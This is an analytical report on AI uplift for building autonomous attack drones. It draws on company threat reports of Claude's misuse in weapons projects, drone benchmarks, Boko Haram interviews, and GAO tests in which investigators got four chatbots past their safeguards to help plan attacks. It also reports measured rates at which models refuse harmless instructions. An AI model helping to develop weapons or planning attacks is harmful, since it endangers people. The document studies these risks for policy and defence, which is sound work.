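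The evaluation was probably Andon Labs' Drone-Bench. World Journal describes Andon Labs fitting a low-cost, off-the-shelf drone with face recognition and testing it with both human-written and AI-written code. The task, type of drone and companies match Anthropic's description, but the setting differs slightly. The OODA Loop brief describes the drone following someone around a house, while Anthropic describes an office.

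If the two are the same, NBC's report is not separate evidence, and people contributed much more than "mostly human-free" suggests. That phrase covers only the flight, not the preparation. A drone that moved smoothly through doorways was also more likely to be running Andon Labs' reference software, because Claude Fable 5's own software had failed at that in the July results. AI may have written most of the reference code, but skilled people directed the work and could tell when the code was wrong.

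A model may since have matched the human-written reference software. Bloj (2026), in *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass Andon Labs' benchmark. If passing means matching the reference software on all five sub-tasks, Astra has solved reconstruction. But the score reported in World Journal was slightly below the reference software's, so passing may require less than a full match. Either way, a pass would not show that a reporter like Smith could get the same software to fly a real drone.

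### What skilled people could already do

In March 2024, more than two years before the NBC report, the engineer Luis Wenus posted a video of a small commercial drone that he and fellow engineer Robert Lukoszko had set up to find people and fly towards them at full speed. They also gave it face recognition. According to Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours*, Wenus began the project "as a game" and said it took only a few hours.

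The "AI" in that headline is the recognition software that guided the drone. Live Science does not mention a chatbot helping to write the code. Wenus thought people still needed technical knowledge to build such a system, but expected the software to become easier to write, partly because of AI coding assistants.

People like Wenus and Lukoszko therefore already rated high on the skill term in the risk formula in 2024, and a chatbot could add little to it except speed. The evidence for their drone is thin, just a post and a video with no count of failed attempts, but it is enough to show that a drone following a person was not new in 2026. The newer development was how much of the software a model could write.

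That development was under way by August 2025, when Burke (2025) described a drone control platform for which AI had written every line of code. Peter Burke, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, demonstrated it on a real drone in flight. The platform could plan and carry out missions automatically, which is close to what Smith attempted almost a year later. Digital Watch's *Scientists use AI to teach drones to program themselves* puts the human work of directing the models at just over 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks, spread over several rounds with several models.

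| Project | Who did it | Reported time | Result in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenus and Lukoszko, 2024 | Two engineers | A few hours | Drone flew towards people |
| Burke, 2025 | A professor and several AI models | Just over 100 hours | Control software worked on a real drone |
| Smith, 2026 | A reporter, chatbots and paid helpers | 11 months | One self-guided flight and a crash |

The difference between a few hours and 11 months reflects different jobs as well as different levels of skill. The engineers started with a finished drone, Burke worked on software, and Smith spent most of his time on the aircraft. Still, Burke's result suggests that models could already produce working flight software around the time Smith began, at least for a user who knew what to ask for.

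Old demonstrations can also return as news. In August 2026, TRT Haber's Turkish report *Bilim insanları, belirli bir kişiyi otonom olarak hedef alabilen yapay zeka destekli* covered Wenus and Lukoszko's drone, which was by then more than two years old. Smith's article and the NBC report appeared the same month and brought two more alarming drones into the headlines, one of which had crashed and one of which was probably Drone-Bench.

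## Misuse that AI companies and researchers have observed

Smith and the engineers whose drones made the news did not want to hurt anyone. Evidence about people who do want to cause harm comes mainly from AI companies, which can examine what suspicious users did with their models, and from researchers who interview former members of armed groups. Unlike benchmarks and experiments, these sources describe real attempts to develop weapons.

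### Six weapons cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, is the most detailed company account. The company says that since its previous threat report, in November 2025, it has identified the use of Claude to develop software for conventional weapons as a new category of misuse, and it describes six cases.

| Country | Who, in Anthropic's assessment | Purpose | What the work produced |
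|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | A small team, probably freelancers | A swarm of autonomous attack drones | Software tested in simulation and loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Yemen | A weapons engineering cell | A guided rocket and longer-range missiles | A test launch of the rocket, which apparently failed |
| China | Someone associated with a defence manufacturer | An anti-torpedo system | A specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the software |
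| China | A defence researcher | Planning attacks on air defences | Twelve versions of a software suite |
| Russia | A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | Tender documents and enquiries to suppliers |
| China | A defence intelligence writer with a team of three | Information on directed-energy weapons | Briefings and a 23-page report |

Only the first case was an attempt to build drones. In the four cases that involved weapons software, Anthropic says the users already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. The other two users did office work for defence organisations. None of the six cases therefore shows a non-expert developing a weapon.

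Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm people cause with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. For the drone and missile cases, its charts show how far the work had progressed through the usual engineering stages. The users might have made some of that progress without AI, and the charts do not measure the harm caused with or without it, so they cannot be used to calculate an uplift ratio.

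Many news outlets, including Reuters in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and The Next Web in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), covered the cases. Both articles rely on Anthropic's own findings about the weapons cases and do not confirm them independently.

### The freelancers' drone swarm

Anthropic assessed that the Russian developers were a small, specialised team that took on both civilian and military work and was not part of the Russian state. They wanted to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and strike them without a human decision.

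The team appeared to have ties to a regional university with a federal research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. Its members also claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and two other Russian programmes. One of these was the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that The Insider (2026) likens to DARPA, the American military's research agency. Anthropic could not verify the funding claims, and freelancers looking for contracts may have reason to exaggerate their backing.

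Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, all created between late 2025 and early 2026. The group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. The drone project began in mid-May 2026. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted by August, so the group could have used Claude for the project for about three and a half months at most.

In that time, the developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write the software and test it in simulation. They also loaded some of it onto real boards, so the project went further than the simulated tests of weapon-guidance software. Running code on a board doesn't show that it can fly an aircraft, however, and Anthropic reports no field tests or combat use. The developers repeatedly used a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as a demonstration target. This makes the intended use clear, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked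 the location.

Anthropic gives no success rates for the software either. A swarm needs everything a single autonomous drone needs, plus coordination between aircraft, so the completion formula applies at least as strongly. Anthropic banned the accounts, which ended Claude's involvement in the project, but the developers would still have had the code they had already saved. Anthropic says it also used what it had learned to improve its safeguards.

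The developers had the intent, the skill and at least some of the hardware. The case is therefore best understood as skilled people using AI to work faster, and it provides no evidence that a novice could have done the same. Even the gain in speed is an inference, because Anthropic does not estimate how long the team would have needed without Claude.

A drone swarm draws on more specialities than a few freelancers are likely to have, so Claude may have written parts that nobody on the team could have written. Anthropic does not separate those parts from the ones that Claude only helped the team finish sooner. Even if Claude did give the team new abilities, its members already knew how to test software on real boards and could probably tell when the software was wrong.

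Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that models from a year earlier would have been worse at optimising software for a drone or a missile. This is consistent with the benchmarks, but it doesn't show who gains most, because a better model helps engineers as well as beginners.

### The missile cell in Yemen

The cell in northern Yemen comes closer to showing new ability. According to Anthropic, it was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and other missile designs. Its members used Claude Code in place of human software engineers and ran several copies of Claude at once, each with its own role.

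The members of the cell evidently knew about rockets, but Anthropic does not say whether they had software engineers or could have recruited any. Claude may have given them a skill from a neighbouring field that they could not otherwise get, or only saved them time and money. Either way, the cell fits the expectation that groups with some technical ability will benefit before complete beginners do.

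The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members returned to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working device. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all, and by the time it banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that could run without Claude.

### Why the cyber cases look different

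Anthropic makes a much stronger claim about cyberattacks in the same report, saying that individual operators ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The Next Web mentions two people, whom Anthropic described as undergraduates in Hunan, who directed groups of AI agents against roughly fifty organisations. Undergraduates may be skilled hackers, so this case is not clear evidence about novices, but it is closer than anything in the weapons cases.

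A likely reason for the difference is that a cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so an agent can carry out a step, see the result and try again without anyone touching equipment. RAND's researchers similarly found that agents quickly solved challenges that had defeated most people using chatbots. In a drone project, an agent can work this way only on the software, so the cyber cases are a poor guide to whether a beginner could finish the project.

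AI-assisted hacking can also help drone developers indirectly. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian state espionage group that used Claude in operations against Ukrainian and European targets, including drone companies. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was made. Here AI helped a capable group steal others' expertise, which is a different danger from a chatbot teaching a beginner.

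### Boko Haram's AI teams

Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, for *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) calls her work one of the first in-depth field studies of how an active terrorist organisation has adopted frontier AI.

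Former members told Juelich that both of the movement's main factions used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, for weapons problems, planning and reviews of past operations. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described foreign operatives coming to train selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. One session reportedly included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters.

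Each faction then set up its own AI teams. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts their size at five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves and had to pass their questions to commanders or team members. The teams were made up of trusted senior people, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers, according to CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*.

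So the people typing the questions were often specialists with some chance of recognising a bad answer, whereas Smith had to hire people to do that. The arrangement also follows an older pattern in terrorist groups' use of drones, in which an outside sponsor supplied expertise the group lacked. Here the outsiders taught commanders to use a tool and the group's own specialists did the rest, but a lone non-expert has neither trainers nor specialists.

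ASIS International reports that some former members said in the interviews that they had used AI to make better armed drones. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* gives a more specific account, but it is about the explosives that drones carried. Neither article describes a drone that flew itself or found its own target.

ASIS International also quotes a passage from the study in which several AI-assisted improvements together "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks". The passage is more likely to illustrate what might happen than to report real attacks, although it sounds like a report when read alone. The surrounding example involves recruiting people with aviation knowledge and studying airport security, which does not resemble the rest of what the former members described. According to HSToday, Juelich does not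 claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible.

The movement could use drones without autonomy. Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* reports that jihadists in the region mostly attack with cheap commercial drones. In one assault on a military base in Nigeria's Borno state, armed drones and ground fighters killed nine soldiers. A group that can do this with piloted, off-the-shelf drones has less reason to attempt the harder task of building autonomous ones.

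### How much the former fighters' accounts can show

Former members credited AI with benefits such as more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, and could not have done so from interviews. Explosives may also improve because their makers get better materials or more practice, so people who credit AI with the whole change may be sincerely mistaken.

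Enthusiasm for AI makes this more likely. One former member told Juelich, "We believe it knows everything". People's opinions about how useful a chatbot is are weak evidence of its effect. In the biology trial, those opinions depended on whether people had used one.

The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes a training exercise, based on a technique that fighters had worked out with AI, in which 18 of them died and eight succeeded. An insurgent movement can continue after losses that would wipe out a cell of three or four people, which is another reason why experience from large groups does not carry over to small ones.

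Mohammed (2026), in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, points out that many of the study's central claims cannot be independently verified. The study has no records from the AI platforms or forensic evidence to check the testimony against. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, which helped people to trust her, and interviewing the same person more than once can reveal contradictions. But the 57 interviews were with only 27 people, some of whom may have heard the same stories from one another.

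The witnesses were also not a random sample of the movement. According to ADF Magazine, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who were last involved in 2024. Such people would know the most about the AI teams, so they are good sources on how the teams worked but poor sources on how common AI use was among everyone else.

Most of the AI use they described is now about two years old. Models have since become much more capable, and developers say their safeguards have improved, so the study cannot show what the same group could get from a chatbot today.

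Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, thinks the interviews support his own findings. He told Modern Ghana that AI is mostly a "force multiplier" and less likely to lead to new weapons. CSIS similarly expects the effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich considers the group's use of AI conventional so far, but takes seriously some former members' accounts of an earlier interest in mass-casualty weapons. These assessments suggest that AI makes existing groups more effective, which could kill many people even if no novice gains the ability to build an autonomous drone.

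### Who is missing from these reports

Anthropic states that it chose its six cases because they were the most notable and novel, and that they are not typical misuse. An engineer designing a missile is more notable than a beginner who asks some clumsy questions about drones and gives up, even if there are many such beginners. The six cases therefore don't show that only professionals try to develop weapons with AI.

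A hypothetical example shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose 100 skilled people and 100 non-experts try to develop weapons with a company's model. The company catches 20 of the skilled people, whose long projects leave a lot of evidence, and five of the non-experts. If it publishes half of the skilled cases and one non-expert case, readers see ten skilled people and one non-expert, although equal numbers tried.

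The reported cases could also underrepresent skilled people, who may be better at concealing their purpose or may do the sensitive work on a model they run themselves. The China-based researcher in Anthropic's fourth case had a self-hosted model connected to the same software. A company would not normally see what such a model does, and it sees none of people's conversations with its competitors' chatbots.

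Even when a company can read a conversation, it may not be able to tell what the user intends. Klein at Anthropic told the New York Times, as quoted by The Next Web, that suspected biological misuse is "incredibly nuanced" and that users don't announce plans to kill people. Intent is also hard to judge with drone software. A program that follows a person could be for filming a cyclist, search and rescue or an attack, and a hobbyist's questions may look like those of a non-expert with violent intentions.

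Companies also know little about what users do outside their conversations with the AI. Anthropic says its view of the Yemeni weapons programme was limited. The report links the test to the cell's return to Claude afterwards for help. If the rocket had flown well, the cell would have had less reason to come back, so a company may be more likely to hear about failures than successes. The lack of a reported flight by the Russian swarm is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that it never flew, since the developers might have flown it without telling Claude.

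Researchers could learn more from company chat records and interviews together than from either alone, because the records show only what a model told someone and the interviews cover only what people remember doing. If a company matched its records to the accounts of former fighters, researchers could check whether the advice the fighters praised was correct and whether it went beyond what they could have found on the web.

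### No documented attack by non-experts

None of these sources documents a completed attack in which non-experts used an autonomous drone built with AI help. Anthropic reports no attack with the Russian swarm, whose developers were not novices. The published accounts of Juelich's study mention armed drones but no autonomous ones, and Paterson and Khalil describe no extremist plot that depended on an autonomous drone.

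The lack of known attacks does not establish a limit on the risk, because nobody knows how many non-experts have tried to build such a drone. Many may have tried and failed, or hardly anyone may have tried.

Investigators might also fail to recognise such an attack. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally learned about weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. A wrecked drone may show where its parts came from, but not whether a person or a model wrote its software, or how much its builder understood.

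## What stands in the way: safeguards, materials and law

A person who wants AI help with an attack drone may find that the model refuses, fail to obtain or assemble the aircraft, or attract police attention. In the risk formula, model safeguards mainly lower *s*, the chance of acquiring the skill. Material limits and drone law mainly lower *h*, the chance of obtaining the hardware, and *c*, the chance of finishing before anyone intervenes.

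### Refusals, classifiers and bans

Companies that offer closed models, which people can use only through the company's own service, train the models to refuse harmful requests. They also run classifiers, separate programs that examine conversations and block those that look dangerous. Their staff investigate suspicious accounts and ban users who break the rules.

Anthropic added classifiers to detect and block requests for help developing weapons after it found people misusing Claude this way. It calls the classifiers imperfect but thinks using and improving them is better than leaving the risk unaddressed. It does not give their error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons requests still succeed or how many ordinary engineering projects the classifiers interrupt.

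Anthropic's *Threat intelligence* page says that investigators review the activity in each case, ban the accounts, use the findings to improve classifiers and policies, and share information with governments when relevant. The first people to try a new kind of misuse may still get a lot of help before the safeguards improve. The Russian developers of the drone swarm, for example, had already tested their software on circuit boards.

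Bans can also be short-lived. In May 2026, Anthropic banned every account it had linked to a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to its models, but the operator was back within days. A ban might disrupt a beginner working alone more than it disrupts an organised service, but there is no published data on how often banned individuals return.

Safeguards can reduce the help someone gets even when they do not stop the person altogether. In another biology case, classifiers kept a researcher studying bird flu from using Anthropic's more capable models for the riskiest work. The company estimates that the researcher got limited uplift, much less than the more capable models would have given. It does not claim that the researcher meant harm.

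### Why dual use makes safeguards imprecise

Drone software is dual-use, meaning the same work can serve good or bad ends. Search-and-rescue and targeting software both have to recognise a person in camera images, estimate where they are and steer the drone towards them, and the code may contain no sign of its purpose.

Anthropic describes this problem in biology, where two toxin research projects went ahead largely unblocked because the same compounds could become medicines. It concludes that a classifier cannot stop all the harmful work without also blocking some useful work, because nobody can reliably tell what a user intends in highly technical fields.

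Harmful requests are also probably a tiny share of all requests about drones, which makes false alarms common even with an accurate classifier. Let *q* be the share of conversations that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful ones that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged conversation is really harmful is:

*qt* / (*qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

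As a hypothetical example, suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. Less than 1% of the flagged conversations would then be harmful, so a company that blocked them all would block about 111 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the harmful share to about 8%, but most of the people blocked would still be hobbyists, students and engineers.

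Anthropic observes that people who state a harmful purpose openly are often not very sophisticated. If so, refusals may work best against the non-experts considered here. But someone who knows nothing about flight software can still be careful about what they reveal.

After its biology cases, Anthropic decided that it could safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted-user programmes, which restrict access to people the company has checked. The same approach could work for drone manufacturers, rescue services and university laboratories. It would suit hobbyists less well, since many have no institution to vouch for them.

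### How models respond to harmful requests

Language models did poorly on an early benchmark of physical safety in drone control. Tang, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models*, tested seven models with more than 400 drone instructions. Some were ordinary flying tasks, and others would endanger people, property or infrastructure, or break aviation rules. Two AI judges assessed the responses, and a simulator checked whether the models' code caused collisions.

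One of the scores measures how well a model recognises and refuses dangerous instructions. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, had the best score, 54.65%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo scored only 12.5%, although it scored 93.75% on ordinary drone control.

Tang and colleagues found that the more useful models tended to be less safe. They suggest that public training data favor working code and contain few examples of code that a model should decline to write. Lack of skill may also have made some models look safer than they were, since a program that doesn't run can't crash a drone. CodeLlama, for example, scored 99.12% for avoiding collisions but did badly at writing working code and following instructions.

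Adding a few examples of safe behaviour to the prompt raised the refusal score of GPT-3.5-turbo from 12.5% to 87.2% and that of Google's Gemini Pro from 25% to 87.5%. Both models could therefore detect far more dangerous instructions than they refused by default. The examples helped much less with unintentionally dangerous instructions, such as a request to take off, fly above a car and land.

These models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The benchmark also tested single instructions to a drone, whereas building an autonomous drone involves asking a long series of engineering questions, so even a perfect score would not show that a model refuses to help build one.

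*UAVBench* (2025) includes questions about drone rules, ethics and security. The best model, Qwen3 235B, answered 82.7% correctly, and GPT-5 Chat answered 79.8%. The models did worse on questions about mission rules and ethical decisions than on those about security threats. The test measures knowledge of the rules, but a model that can identify a flight as illegal might still write the code for it.

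*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) measures refusal directly, but for a health-care robot. The 72 models tested refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions, and 44 of them refused fewer than 10%. Models that carried out fewer harmful instructions were not noticeably more likely to refuse harmless ones (rank correlation −0.10).

Within a single company's models, however, the two were closely related. The correlation was −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models, so the safer models in each family also tended to refuse harmless instructions more often. These samples are small, but they suggest that a developer may make its own models somewhat less useful by making them stricter, even if the industry as a whole shows no such trade-off.

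In tests published in November 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, got help planning attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the four companies.

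The results show that safeguards at all four companies could fail, but they do not measure uplift. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over ordinary web searches. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but had not done one. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from what the investigators had added.

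The investigators tested models from spring 2026, and all four companies say they have made improvements since. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, when a real attacker would already have had the answers.

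### Do safety frameworks cover conventional weapons?

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to apply stronger safeguards before releasing it or continuing to use it. The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set thresholds in areas such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, but none has a threshold for conventional weapons such as drones. Companies revise these frameworks often, so the current versions may differ.

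Anthropic covers conventional weapons in other ways. Its rules for users, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), ban designing weapons and the means of delivering them. This ban restricts users, whereas a capability threshold would require the company to act once a model became capable enough. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says that, before releasing a model, the company assesses risks in areas such as cyber harm, high-yield explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Drone software is not among the examples, though the list is not presented as complete.

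A threshold could make companies act sooner. In biology, Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on its recent models because it could no longer rule out that they would help with dangerous research. For conventional weapons, it added classifiers after finding misuse.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two fields differently. An engineered virus could kill far more people than a single drone, and the frameworks exist mainly to prevent catastrophes on that scale. A threshold for drone software would also be hard to define, because a model that writes excellent software for rescue drones has most of the skill needed to write it for harmful ones. Companies could still commit to testing how well new models write drone software before release, without promising to withhold a model that does well.

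### Open-weight models

A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but cannot apply its own classifiers and bans to copies that people run themselves. CodeLlama had the best refusal score in the 2024 benchmark, yet Meta could not enforce that behaviour on other people's computers.

Open-weight models therefore limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. Suppose a non-expert has a chance *s*₍closed₎ of acquiring the skill with the best closed model and *s*₍open₎ with the best open-weight one. If safeguards made closed models completely useless for weapons work, the most risk they could remove from that person would be:

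*i* × (*s*₍closed₎ − *s*₍open₎) × *h* × *c*

Safeguards on closed models can greatly reduce the risk as long as those models are much better than open-weight ones, as they were in Anthropic's strike tests. The safeguards become less useful as open-weight models catch up. Under the formula, the first very capable open-weight model also matters more than later ones of similar ability, because the later ones would change *s*₍open₎ very little.

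The case for restricting release rests on this loss of control. If a company discovers that its closed model is helping people build weapons, it can change the safeguards that day, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Restrictions could include a ban on releasing models above a certain level of ability or a requirement to test them first. Anthropic wants urgent research into more robust safety methods for open-weight models and thinks their ability to spread military expertise deserves careful consideration, but it doesn't call for a ban. Because Anthropic sells access to closed models, it would benefit commercially from limits on its open-weight competitors, so its claims should be examined closely, though they may still be right.

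The case against restriction starts with the benefits of open-weight models, which Anthropic acknowledges are many. Researchers can examine and modify them, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and users do not depend on a few large companies. Restrictions would certainly burden all these people to prevent harm by a very small number. It is unclear how much harm they would prevent, because no published experiment has measured how much any model helps people build drones.

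National rules might also have little effect. If the United States stopped its companies from releasing such models, people there could still download foreign ones, such as China's Kimi K3. Supporters of restrictions can answer that this is a reason for international agreement, and that testing before release would be much less burdensome than a ban. The dispute depends partly on the size of the remaining gap. That gap varied so much between tasks in Anthropic's tests that a single general measure of model ability would be a poor basis for a rule.

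### Hardware, explosives and testing

Besides software, a builder needs an aircraft that flies reliably, somewhere to test it and, for many kinds of attack, explosives. As models make the software easier, these physical limits make up more of the remaining difficulty. Suppose a model raised a group's chance of acquiring the skill from 10% to 90%, while the group's chance of then obtaining the hardware stayed at 5%. The chance of having both would rise ninefold, from 0.5% to 4.5%, but even a perfect model could not raise it above 5%. Halving the chance of obtaining the hardware would halve the overall chance at any level of skill. Material limits can therefore keep the overall risk low even when AI multiplies it.

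Smith spent months on the aircraft and one day on the software, which supports the view that hardware is now the harder part for a beginner. But material limits constrain small attacks less than large ones. An army needs thousands of drones, a steady supply of munitions and systems that work under fire, while a lone attacker needs one aircraft. Tang and colleagues chose drones for their study partly because programmable ones cost only about $100. Buying a finished drone also avoids most of the assembly work that delayed Smith. Testing matters less if the attacker, unlike an army, can accept a high chance of failure.

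The difficulty of getting explosives is probably the strongest material barrier for someone who wants to kill many people. Governments control explosives, and trying to obtain them can alert the police long before any flight. Following or watching a person requires no explosives, so software like that in Drone-Bench could enable stalking even if it did not enable an armed attack.

Nobody has measured how much AI changes these physical limits. Anthropic says that finding out whether and how models help people overcome them is a critical task for future research. Until that research is done, it would be unwise to assume that hardware will stay as difficult for beginners as it was for Smith.

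### Registration and remote identification

Drone laws can make preparations for an attack easier to notice and give police grounds to act, though they won't deter someone already planning murder. The main tools are registration, which links a drone to its owner, and remote identification, which requires a drone to broadcast an identity while it flies.

The United States requires most registered drones to broadcast identifying and location data in a signal called Remote ID. *Drones For Them But Not For Us?* (Stanley, 2026), an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union, compares the serial number in the signal to a car's licence plate. Anyone nearby can read it with a phone, but only the authorities can look up the owner. The European Union made remote identification mandatory for many drones in 2024, and Japan requires it for drones heavier than 100 grams.

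Paterson and Khalil explain that if nearly all lawful drones identify themselves, security staff at a sensitive site can spend less time on careless hobbyists and treat an unidentified drone as potentially hostile. Remote identification is therefore mainly a way to sort flights, and its value depends on how many lawful users comply.

### Who may stop a drone

In the United States, the Safer Skies Act, passed in December 2025, gave state and local police new authority to protect certain sites from drones and greatly expanded the legal power to take drones down. An executive order earlier that year had required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write long-delayed rules restricting drone flights over critical infrastructure. The federal government also set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to coordinate the agencies involved.

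Other countries have taken similar steps. Britain expanded police powers in 2021, after drone sightings disrupted Gatwick Airport. Germany has moved to let its armed forces neutralise drones over critical infrastructure, and Australia is considering counter-drone equipment for its police.

Paterson and Khalil think governments should go further. They recommend that each country have one unit to coordinate its domestic counter-drone work, bringing together police, aviation regulators and intelligence services. The unit would also test equipment for use in populated areas, where military methods can endanger bystanders. Countries would share what they learned, even if their laws differed.

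Paterson and Khalil also want governments to require safety features, including remote identification and geofencing, which keeps drones out of restricted areas. Manufacturers would have to meet these requirements before selling their drones, and government inspectors would check that they did. Paterson and Khalil argue that the large markets must agree on common standards, or manufacturers will design for the least strict standard. They expect enforcement costs and political disagreement to make this difficult.

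Their remaining proposal is a shared international database of prohibited designs for 3D-printed drone components, which file-sharing sites and printer manufacturers could use to block them. Similar systems already exist for 3D-printed guns. They want the list to stay narrow because many printed drone parts have lawful uses, and they warn that broader rules could alienate hobbyists and stifle innovation.

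All three recommendations concern aircraft, parts and the agencies that deal with them. The coordination units would have to keep up with advances in AI, but the brief proposes no rules for the models that write drone software. Its measures would complement safeguards on AI models. They have the advantage of applying equally to people who use open-weight models or no AI at all.

### The ACLU's objection

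Stanley argues that American drone policy is heading towards a system in which police, government agencies and large companies can fly freely but ordinary people cannot. He accepts that drones pose real security threats and that some places should be off limits. But he describes attacks and deliberate threats as extremely rare, and attributes nearly all unauthorised flights to careless pilots. Security officials have told him that finding the pilot and talking to them resolves virtually all such cases.

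Stanley objects that the powers Congress granted in December 2025 lack checks and balances and do not protect uses such as journalism. In February 2026, the Trump administration then moved to let immigration and other homeland security officials ban, seize and take down drones. Under its order, flying a drone over a moving immigration-enforcement vehicle counts as a violation of national defence airspace, just as flying one over a military base does. Stanley also cites past cases in which police falsely accused people of endangering officers with drones.

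Drones may also become harder to buy, because in December 2025 the US administration introduced a broad ban on foreign-made ones. Stanley reports that the Chinese company DJI had about 80% of the American market, and that the US version of one $800 DJI drone cost three times as much and performed worse. Higher prices could slightly reduce the number of people able to attempt an attack, but someone who needs only one drone may pay more for it. Photographers, students and community groups would bear most of the cost.

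Companies, meanwhile, may gain better access to airspace. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It expects commercial operators to make most of these flights. Private firms would manage the traffic, and Stanley fears they could favour a delivery company over a journalist who wanted to film a protest in the same place.

Stanley writes as an advocate, and his claim about careless pilots is based on conversations with officials rather than a published count. It is compatible with Paterson and Khalil's evidence that plots are increasing, since plots can become more common and still be rare. Their rarity supports part of his argument, because police, like a classifier, would face more false alarms than real threats. In an emergency, though, an officer has far less time than a company's investigator to tell a false alarm from a real threat, and a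 mistake in either direction could injure someone.

He wants Congress to define the power to take down drones narrowly, guard against its abuse and give pilots a fair way to challenge what officials do. He also wants the public to be able to identify the operators of government and corporate drones, which would apply the principle behind Remote ID to the institutions that enforce it. At a conference in 2025, he heard a police officer call Remote ID "a huge problem for law enforcement" because criminals could use it to recognise police drones.
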